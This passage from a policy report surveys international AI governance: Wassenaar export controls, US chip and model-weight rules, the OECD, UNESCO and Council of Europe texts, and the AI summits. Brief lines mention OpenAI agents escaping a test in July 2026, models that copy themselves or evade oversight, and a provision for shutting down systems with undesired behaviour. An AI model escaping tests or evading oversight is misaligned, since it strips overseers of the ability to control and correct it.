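The Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War body through which 17 states had kept sensitive goods from the Soviet bloc. Russia was a founding member, but China has never joined. Members keep one list of arms and another of dual-use goods and technologies, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*. Dual-use has its narrow sense here, so the second list covers goods such as lasers, computers and navigation equipment that an army could also use.

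A change to the lists takes four steps:

1. A member proposes an entry, often with a technical threshold such as the power of a laser.
2. Specialists from the member states work on the wording in an Experts Group.
3. The Plenary, which normally meets in Vienna each December, adopts the change by consensus and in confidence.
4. Each state writes the entry into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license.

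The last step, putting the agreed list into national law, is relatively easy because the law usually already provides a way to adopt it. In the European Union, the Commission can amend the dual-use list by itself to reflect changes agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, unless the Parliament or the Council objects within two months. The new list then binds exporters in all 27 EU countries, including Cyprus, which does not belong to the Arrangement. There is no similar procedure for General Assembly resolutions, so a ministry that wants to make the Assembly's advice on testing AI binding has to draft a bill.

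Matching entry numbers also make it easy to trace a rule back to the Wassenaar list. Entry 4.A.5 on that list is 4A005 on both the European and the American lists. Most items on national lists come from multilateral lists of this kind, according to *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018).

Members also tell one another about some of the sales to non-member countries that they refuse. A member can still approve a sale that another has refused, but it will probably know about the refusal.

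### The intrusion software entry

In 2011 Egyptian protesters entered a state security building and found an offer to sell the agency spyware called FinFisher, made by a British-German company. Similar reports about European spyware led Britain to propose a new control, and in December 2013 the Wassenaar Plenary added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list.

To meet the definition, intrusion software had to be designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path to make it run instructions from outside. The drafters controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, a term that in export control includes technical information. They did not control the software itself, since doing so would have made a traveller with an infected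 phone an exporter.

The technology control also applied to defensive security work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could use it. Such a program typically bypasses protections and makes the target run outside instructions, so sending the details to a manufacturer abroad could count as exporting controlled technology. The computer scientist Sergey Bratus and three colleagues pointed out in 2014 that some defensive tools also change how a running program behaves, so the definition closely fit ordinary security engineering.

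The EU added the entry to its list at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Companies with engineers in several countries feared they would need a licence to discuss flaws in their own products. That autumn HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

The department shelved the draft, and American diplomats went back to Vienna to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and narrowed the control on tools. The United States adopted the entry in October 2021, and its rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

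The original wording described what a program does, which was a problem because an attacker's program and a researcher's proof of concept can do the same thing. The amendment added an exemption that depends on the reason for an exchange. Customs officers cannot measure that reason as they would the power of a laser, and a spyware dealer can claim to be a researcher. The exemption was still worth making, because the original wording mostly frightened people who wanted to obey the law.

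The control did have some effect. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, which then had to apply separately for sales outside the EU.

A general-purpose AI model probably falls outside the entry, since nobody "specially designed" it to produce intrusion software, even if it is very good at doing so. The common list also exempts software in the public domain, which would cover many open-weight models. Members could try to base a new entry on what a model can do, but they would meet the same difficulty as in 2013.

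### Russia's veto

Consensus became much harder to reach after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most other members were restricting exports to Russia, which had little reason to approve a longer list of items they could withhold. Russia has used its veto to block updates, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The European Commission (2025) likewise attributed the small number of changes across several export control bodies in 2024 to Russia's behaviour.

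The Arrangement still functions. In December 2025 its members revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). These changes are useful, but they leave out much of the technology that governments worry about most.

Governments have dealt with blocked Wassenaar proposals mainly by imposing their own controls and encouraging other countries to match them. In September 2024 the United States imposed its own worldwide controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and other advanced equipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes an accompanying licence exception, "implemented export controls", under which countries that adopt equivalent controls can qualify for easier trade. This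 gives them a reason to copy the American list without a Wassenaar decision.

Seven European countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, first wrote national lists, which differed in wording and coverage. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) then added blocked items to the common EU list. The additions cover quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing chips.

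The Commission's power to amend the list extends to commitments that member states have accepted, including in bodies such as Wassenaar. The Commission treated the blocked controls as such commitments, although the Arrangement had not adopted them. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) notes that people often call this "Wassenaar minus one". The Commission read "accepted" generously, but neither the Parliament nor the Council stopped the regulation, which the EU published on 14 November 2025 (European Studies Unit, *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*). The next update followed a year later (AEB, *Check your material master*, 2026).

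SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, observes that even in these workarounds, states and the EU adopted controls on items that members had already proposed and discussed in the Arrangement. Members still use the Arrangement to draft controls, although governments outside the smaller group may never adopt them.

### The American chip rules

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. These US rules on AI chips did not come from a Wassenaar entry. They also apply to some chips made abroad. A chip made in Taiwan, for example, can need a US licence because its manufacturer used American technology.

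BIS's first definition of the controlled chips lasted about a year. It covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the A800, a version for China that stayed below the data-exchange threshold. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), published that October, removed this threshold and extended the controls to the A800. Measuring a chip is easier than judging a program's purpose, but companies can design products that fall just below a published threshold.

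The United States also needed cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of the most important chipmaking machines. After talks with Washington, both countries tightened their own export rules on this equipment in 2023. Because the three governments acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, they could agree within months and Russia could not veto the decision.

The United States has also loosened one of its rules. Since 15 January 2026 BIS has considered applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to half the volume sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. It implies that the United States will tolerate some Chinese use of such chips,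 so the American case for controls now rests more on limiting quantity and choosing customers.

### The control on model weights

The United States also tried to control trained AI models themselves. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined worldwide licensing for advanced chips with a new control on model weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying it to countries and companies that accepted safeguards.

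The control on weights applied only to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to many countries, even to its own data centres there. BIS exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, because restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download an equally powerful model.

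The rule therefore restricted files that companies already wanted to keep secret, but not those that were freely available. It could still have been useful, because a company may guard its weights less carefully than a government would like, particularly in a rented building abroad, and the rule would have made security a condition of moving them. But it could not stop developers from publishing their weights, and a competitor's release could suddenly remove the reason for controlling a model.

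The rule's effectiveness was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Companies had been given until 15 May to comply. Industry and allied governments had protested, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The formal withdrawal came 18 months later and also removed 4E091, the entry for model weights, from the American list.

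Models remained subject to export law after that entry was abandoned. In June 2026, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. An order to one company is quicker to issue than a general rule, but other companies cannot base their plans on it.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export of the computer, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That made sense when export control was mostly about where a machine was, but location matters much less for training a model.

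The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres overseas would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. If these estimates were roughly right, the rental market was a much bigger gap in the American controls than smuggling.

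The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close the remote-access loophole with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will review applications case by case. Data centres that already have such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

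"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and about 760 of them reach 12 million. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold. The rule therefore allows much ordinary research but would hamper a frontier laboratory.

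It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products that people see online, because BIS considers them less of a threat. But customers can switch the same chips to training a language model, so a data centre owner will have to know what its customers are running, which they may not want to reveal.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone there will divert them to China. None of the five belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS issued the rule without the usual prior notice and comment. The rule is already in force, and BIS is accepting comments until January 2027.

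### Security or denial?

The main argument for acting alone or in a small group is speed. A laboratory can train a new model in months, while Russia can hold up a Wassenaar entry for years. In its November rule, BIS lists the uses it fears, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It cannot inspect a foreign laboratory to see which of these, if any, is under way, but restricting chips at least slows every large training run by a rival, including the dangerous ones.

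The objection to limiting computing power is that it holds back beneficial models too. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and objected to what it sees as American interference in China's trade with other countries. The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

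Many developing countries share the broader complaint, as they showed in Geneva when they demanded access to AI. In December 2021, before the chip rules existed, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on the peaceful use of technology, which recorded concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The vote was divided, and most of the support came from those countries.

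The Arrangement can reasonably be defended on the grounds that it states that its controls do not impede genuine civilian trade or target any state or group of states, and that it leaves licensing to each government. A hospital that wants a listed laser can usually hope to get a licence. The American chip rules are harder to defend on those grounds because they classify customers largely by where their parent company has its headquarters.

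The treatment of the five added countries is especially awkward. In Malaysia, for example, a local company needs a licence for advanced chips, while an American-owned data centre can avoid this requirement by meeting reporting conditions. BIS can argue that it has more power over American owners and so can trust their reports more. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and a government trying to build its own AI industry will notice that advantage before it considers BIS's reasoning.

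China's position also has a weakness, because China itself withholds goods from rivals. It seems to object more to being the target of export controls than to the controls themselves. In December 2024 it retaliated against American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in products from chips to military equipment. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. It later suspended the ban under a trade truce and extended the suspension on 24 November 2026, a week after protesting against the new chip rule.

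The objection is more persuasive when it comes from a country that controls neither the chips nor the minerals. The United States could address part of it by assessing data centres in the five countries under its rules according to their security and customers, regardless of who owns them. Chinese companies would still face limits, but a local hospital system or university would have a clearer way to show that it is not a front for anyone.

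### The four questions

1. **What did the forum produce?** The Wassenaar Arrangement produced two common control lists, which its members still update. Its debates also produced wording that states have used despite Russia's veto.
2. **Whom does it bind?** The lists commit members politically. They bind exporters legally once a state or the EU writes them into law.
3. **Which national law or institution can be traced to it?** The EU's dual-use list and the American rule of 2021 on intrusion software both can, down to the entry numbers. The American chip rules cannot.
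4. **Would the state have acted anyway?** On chips, the United States did. On intrusion software it probably would not have adopted this control by itself, since it spent years resisting the original wording. Britain might well have, because it proposed the entry. Smaller members with no specialists of their own are the likeliest to have controls they would otherwise never have written.

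## The OECD principles, the UNESCO recommendation and the Council of Europe treaty

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement routinely turn its lists into national law. There is no such routine for general principles on AI, so the bodies that write them have tried other methods. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, offers wording that legislators can copy. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, helps governments assess how ready they are for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, has written a treaty. The OECD's wording has spread most widely, while the treaty had not entered into force by early December 2026.

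### The OECD principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers adopted on 22 May, was the first standard on AI agreed between governments. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society had met four times to work out what it should cover. In June the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

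Five of the OECD principles are for anyone who builds or runs AI, and cover inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. Five recommendations for governments cover research funding, access to data and computing, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The principles and recommendations are not legally binding, but the OECD expects countries that have adopted them to do their best to follow them.

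All 38 OECD members have adhered to the OECD principles, along with roughly ten other countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay among these other countries. Most developing countries have not adhered.

The OECD's 2019 principles already included a recommendation that AI systems stay safe under "foreseeable use or misuse". In 2024 ministers added safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse, which is dual use in the broad sense. They also added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that shows "undesired behaviour". This provision covers cases in which nobody has misused anything, such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

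### How the definition spread

The definition of an AI system is the most copied part of the OECD recommendation. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, mainly to cover generative AI. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) traces both versions into American law. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act contains the European version.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | US federal law, 2020 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Colorado AI Act, 2024 |
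|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | "machine-based system" | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Its objectives | "human-defined" | Same | "explicit or implicit" | Same as 2023 | Same as 2023 |
| What it does | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Same | "infers" how to generate outputs, now including "content" | Same as 2023 | Same as 2023, reordered |
| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | Same | "physical or virtual environments" | Same as 2023 | Same as 2023 |
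| Autonomy | "varying levels" | Left out | Systems vary | "varying levels" | Left out |
| Learning after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems vary | "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Left out |

The US law repeats 22 consecutive words of the OECD's 2019 definition, and the AI Act repeats 30 consecutive words of the 2023 one, overlaps too long to be coincidental.

In the European case there is also a paper trail. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had defined AI as software made with any of a list of techniques. When the OECD adopted its new definition, CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that the EU was expected to use it, and negotiators reached a political deal on the Act a month later. According to the Act's Recital 12, the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". (Adams and colleagues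 list the Act among the users of the 2019 definition, but its final wording clearly follows the later one.)

Some of the influence probably also ran from the EU to the OECD. The Commission's 2021 draft included "content" among the things an AI system can produce, more than two years before the OECD added the word. Twenty-two EU countries belong to the OECD, and the EU takes part in its work, so many of the same governments worked on both texts.

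The American case is stronger evidence of influence, because Congress already had another definition. A defence law it passed in 2018 described AI in five ways, including as a system "designed to think or act like a human". Two years later, in a law coordinating AI policy across the government, Congress used the OECD's wording instead. It added a sentence on how such systems perceive their surroundings, build models and draw inferences, which also closely follows a description by the OECD's experts.

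Presidents Biden and Trump then put the 2020 definition into six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI but kept using the same definition, which suggests that such definitions can outlast the policies built on them.

The definition of AI in Colorado's Act is harder to trace. One contributor to Adams and colleagues' handbook traces it to the OECD's revised definition. Another thinks it comes from a draft of the EU's Act and from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. Both may be right, since the EU draft and the NIST guidance had borrowed from the OECD. Colorado passed its Act in May 2024 and then postponed it.

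### The same words with different effects

A definition determines which systems a law covers but not what their makers have to do. The 2020 US law organises research and policy within the government. Colorado wrote its Act to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, while the EU bans some uses of AI and regulates others.

Officials can also read the same words differently. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, writing in the handbook, finds the 2023 definition confusing. She asks what an implicit objective is, and objects that "infers" makes a program sound as if it thinks. A traditional weather forecast, calculated from physics equations, would fit the definition, although few people would call it AI. She also regrets that the OECD removed the reference to humans, since humans set the objectives.

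The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) deal with some of these problems. They explain implicit objectives as unstated goals that can be deduced from a system's behaviour. They exclude from the definition both simple programs that only follow human-written rules and some long-established statistical methods, such as linear regression used to speed up optimisation. This is a sensible reading, but it is a European one, and a court in Denver could interpret nearly the same words to include the regression. Even in Europe the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the definition means.

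### Military AI and the EU's Act

The definition covers a program that selects targets as well as one that reads X-rays, so EU legislators had to exclude military AI separately. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24 justifies this partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and partly by the role of public international law in military matters.

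The EU AI Act's military exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, so a company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a city council has to follow the Act for the council's version. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify says that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act.

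Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi objects that this comes too late, because by then regulators cannot fully examine how the developer collected data and trained the model. Gambula replies that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are "de facto mandatory". Those standards may well make a system reliable for soldiers, but an army has little reason to check whether its software treats welfare claimants fairly. It may also be unable to show classified training data to a civilian regulator.

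The EU helps pay for such systems. Its defence fund has put €18 million into FaRADAI, which develops AI for military settings with little data, and €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the response to cyber incidents on military networks. Companies in both projects also develop dual-use technology. Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to these systems after a project ends.

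National security is a vaguer category than defence. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that it is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. An intelligence service and a police force could use the same face-recognition program to look for the same suspect, and perhaps only the police would have to comply with the Act.

### The Hiroshima code

The OECD principles are too general to guide a company with a new frontier model. In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), under Japan's presidency, drew up a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI and named the process after Hiroshima, where its leaders had met. The code, published that October, has 11 points. Under it, developers should test models before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what the models can and cannot do, protect model weights from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated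 content.

The code is also more specific about danger than the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions. It lists risks that developers should look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber abilities, and models that copy themselves.

The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD developed a standard questionnaire, tried it out in 2024 and launched it in February 2025. Developers describe how they assess risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. The twenty organisations that reported in the first round included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and SoftBank, but no major Chinese developer.

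Participating companies all answer the same questions, so readers can see which ones have outsiders test their models and which avoid the subject. But the OECD does not verify the answers, so developers are assessing themselves, a weakness the UN's scientific panel warned about. Companies also face no penalty for not taking part.

In April 2024 Japan included the Hiroshima commitments in its national guidelines for businesses that use or develop AI. This is a clear example of the commitments affecting national policy, but Japan had led the talks that produced them.

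### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. UNESCO had 193 member countries at the time, including China and Russia, and few texts on AI have had wider support. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of international texts on AI, describes the Recommendation as the only one agreed by all recognised countries, which is a slight overstatement because the United States was not then a member.

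Parts of the UNESCO recommendation are surprisingly strict. Member states agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to it. China joined that consensus but was able to keep its camera networks because the recommendation is not binding.

UNESCO's main tool for getting governments to act is the readiness assessment. Once a government agrees to take part, a local team answers a long list of questions about the country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. The questions might include whether people can challenge an automated decision and whether universities teach AI ethics. The team also consults officials, companies and campaigners. UNESCO then publishes a report with recommendations for that country.

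By 2025 UNESCO counted more than 70 countries that had started an assessment, including some that had not finished it.

Chile was among the first to finish, in 2023. It had adopted a national AI policy in 2021, and in May 2024 the government published an update with more on governance and ethics, which it said followed UNESCO's recommendations. That month it also sent Congress an AI bill that sorts systems by level of risk, as the EU's Act does, so the EU probably influenced the bill more than UNESCO did.

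The method suits ministries with few AI specialists because it gives them advice about their own country instead of a list of values. But a government can accept and publicize the report without acting on it.

The United States, which rejoined UNESCO in 2023, is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. When the Trump administration announced this in July 2025, it accused the agency of promoting divisive social and cultural causes and objected to its admission of Palestine as a member. The departure will hardly affect American AI policy, which was never based on the recommendation. But the United States has provided about 8 per cent of UNESCO's budget, and countries that rely on the agency's staff for help may notice the loss of funding.

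### What the Council of Europe treaty requires

The Council of Europe's treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It will be the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign it, at a ceremony in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Eunews, 2024).

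A state that joins the Council of Europe treaty must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights and does not undermine its elections, courts or other democratic institutions. It must take measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and assess risks repeatedly during a system's life. It must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

The Council of Europe treaty requires states to ensure that people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected can complain and get enough information to do so effectively. For example, if a welfare agency stops someone's payments because a program has flagged them as a likely fraudster, that person should be able to find out what role the program played and challenge the decision. States must also set up independent oversight at home and report on their progress to a conference of the treaty's members,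 but the treaty has no court of its own and does not provide for fines.

#### Private firms

The United States and some other countries wanted the Council of Europe treaty to cover only public authorities, while others wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise they reached, the full duties apply to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's duties to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

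The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations on how parties will address private firms under the treaty. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to them, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

The flexibility helped bring in countries with large technology industries. It also allows two members to comply with the treaty while giving people very different protection from a bank's credit-scoring program.

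#### Defence and national security

The treaty excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still be consistent with applicable international law, including human rights law. This condition mostly repeats duties that states already have, though it at least serves as a reminder to intelligence services.

The treaty also largely exempts research on unreleased systems, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights or democracy. That exception has looked like one of the more useful parts of the treaty since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, though it may have seemed minor when negotiators wrote it in 2024.

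#### Signatures and ratifications

Albania became the treaty's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe members, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

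Signing does not make a state a party. The European Parliament consented to the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. In late October the Dutch database still showed no other ratification, and none had become public by early December.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member, so four more signatories have to ratify. Once these conditions are met, three months must pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if all four had ratified on 5 December 2026, it would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027.

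### How the texts balance benefit and harm

The OECD's ministers began with what AI could do for welfare, growth and productivity. They treated trust partly as a condition for adopting the technology, and hoped that trustworthiness would become "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". In this approach, safety and profit mostly go together. They often do, but a company may earn more from a voice-cloning program if it does little to vet its customers.

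UNESCO's members based their recommendation on human dignity. They accepted that AI can bring great benefits but wanted anyone who chooses an AI method to show that it is suitable and proportionate. A school could easily justify using AI to translate letters to parents, but would need a much stronger reason to use it to monitor pupils' faces for signs of boredom.

The Council of Europe's treaty acknowledges AI's benefits in its preamble and encourages safe experiments, but most of its duties are about preventing harm. This is normal for a human rights treaty, because it is much harder for a person to complain that the government failed to invent a useful program than that an existing one violated their privacy.

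These approaches work best when someone can judge a particular use. They help less with a model that finds software flaws, because the developer has to decide whether to release the model before knowing who will use it. The OECD calls for safeguards "appropriate to the context", which leaves most of that decision to the developer. The Hiroshima code comes closer to addressing the problem because it calls for companies to look for the dangerous ability itself.

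### Measuring whether principles change laws

Researchers have tried several ways to measure the effect of such texts, but most measure activity or similarity. The OECD reviewed national initiatives that countries had reported to its database by May 2023. The review shows what governments were doing, but a government can file almost any AI programme under one of ten broad principles. The following year the OECD concluded that its recommendation was a "significant and useful international reference" for national policy, which is probably true, though the OECD was judging its own work.

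Another approach is to compare national documents. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) analysed 74 national AI strategies and found that 71 supported national AI research, as the OECD recommends. This is weak evidence of the OECD's influence, because governments would probably include such support anyway. Less obvious shared policies would be better evidence, but the study found more variation in those. EU member states, for example, gave diversity and inclusion less prominence than the European Commission did.

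*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) examined the gap between principles and practice. It covered 100 principles from 29 countries, and 121 implementations, such as guidelines, standards and software tools, from only 14. At least 15 countries therefore had principles but no implementations in the data. The researchers collected their material online, and some countries may have published less than others. Even so, the result is a good reason not to count principles as policies.

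A third method is to search for copied text. The ACLU (2026), the American civil liberties organisation, used software to find language reused across AI bills in the United States. The same method could test the influence of international principles. It would easily find the OECD's words in the AI Act, but might miss them in Colorado's act, where the longest identical run is only seven words because the drafters rearranged the sentence.

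Even identical wording does not show why a legislator chose it. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists in which governments describe the AI they use, explains that researchers also have to show a connection between the adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, a shared professional network or a policymaker's own account.

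Fritz and Giardini (2024) tracked over 600 AI policy developments from 2021 onwards and compared national rules with the OECD principles. With so many developments, a researcher will find matches for almost any principle. A stronger test of the principles' influence would compare countries that adhered in 2019 with similar countries that did not, and check whether their laws diverged afterwards. This comparison would still be difficult, because the countries that adhered were already more interested in AI policy.

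### Did states just cite what they already wanted?

The EU will apply the Council of Europe treaty to companies through the AI Act, which it had passed before the treaty opened for signature. It may also have helped shape the treaty around its own law, since, as Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* notes, the EU spreads its standards partly by including them in international agreements. Norway's promise to apply the treaty to private firms also required little extra of it, because it is adopting the EU's Act anyway.

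The EU's AI Act is another possible explanation, besides the OECD principles, for AI legislation elsewhere. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker of parliaments' work on AI, IPU (2026), credits the Act with influencing legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, counters that few countries have copied the Act. Those that did borrow from it may have adopted some of the OECD's wording without anyone in their parliaments having read the principles.

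The objection is weaker for the OECD's definition of AI. Congress and the European Commission had both written their own definitions, but both laws ended up with the OECD's wording. They would have regulated or coordinated AI anyway, but probably in somewhat different terms. The shared wording lets a company that sells in several markets start from one description of what counts as AI, even if the duties differ.

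Switzerland may be the best test of whether the Council of Europe treaty changes national law. It decided not to copy the EU's AI Act and, according to CEPA, plans to implement the treaty through targeted changes to existing laws. If parliament passes those changes, their explanatory documents should show which ones the treaty required. Some reform was likely anyway, because Swiss officials had been studying AI rules before they chose the treaty as a basis. But the content of the reform would be easier to trace to an international text than that of almost any other AI policy.

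### The four questions

1. **What did the forum produce?** The OECD produced principles, a much-copied definition and a reporting framework for the G7's code. UNESCO produced a recommendation and a method for assessing countries, and the Council of Europe produced a treaty.
2. **Whom does it bind?** The treaty will bind the states that ratify it once it enters into force. The other texts are voluntary.
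3. **Which national law or institution can be traced to it?** The definitions in the EU's AI Act and the US law of 2020 come largely from the OECD. Chile's updated AI policy followed UNESCO's assessment, and Japan's business guidelines include the Hiroshima commitments.
4. **Would the state have acted anyway?** The EU and the United States would have, though probably with different definitions. Chile already had a policy and might have updated it later or with less on ethics. Switzerland was considering rules before it signed the treaty, but would have had less reason to choose these ones.

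## The AI summits and the government institutes that test models

Unlike the OECD and UNESCO, the AI summits have no staff, no budget and no members who meet regularly. A government offers to host each summit, chooses the guests and leads the drafting of a declaration. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The declarations have included less and less about the dangers of AI. The summits also encouraged governments to set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. These institutes have probably mattered more than the declarations.

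### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed | Main benefits named | Main harms named | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Health, education, science, clean energy | Misuse and loss of control, with possibly "catastrophic" results | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, then ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Innovation, better public services | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade oversight | China, Russia |
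| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including the EU and the African Union | Wider access, jobs, sustainable growth | Concentrated markets, damage to public information, energy use | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Access to AI, growth, skills | "Potential security aspects", energy use | None of the main AI powers |

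The Bletchley summit's main diplomatic achievement was that the United States and China endorsed the same warning. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned that frontier models could do catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of human control. The governments were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised research and further meetings but did not promise any rules.

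The next day, a smaller group that did not include China went further. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), records that ten governments, the EU and ten companies backed cooperation on safety testing.

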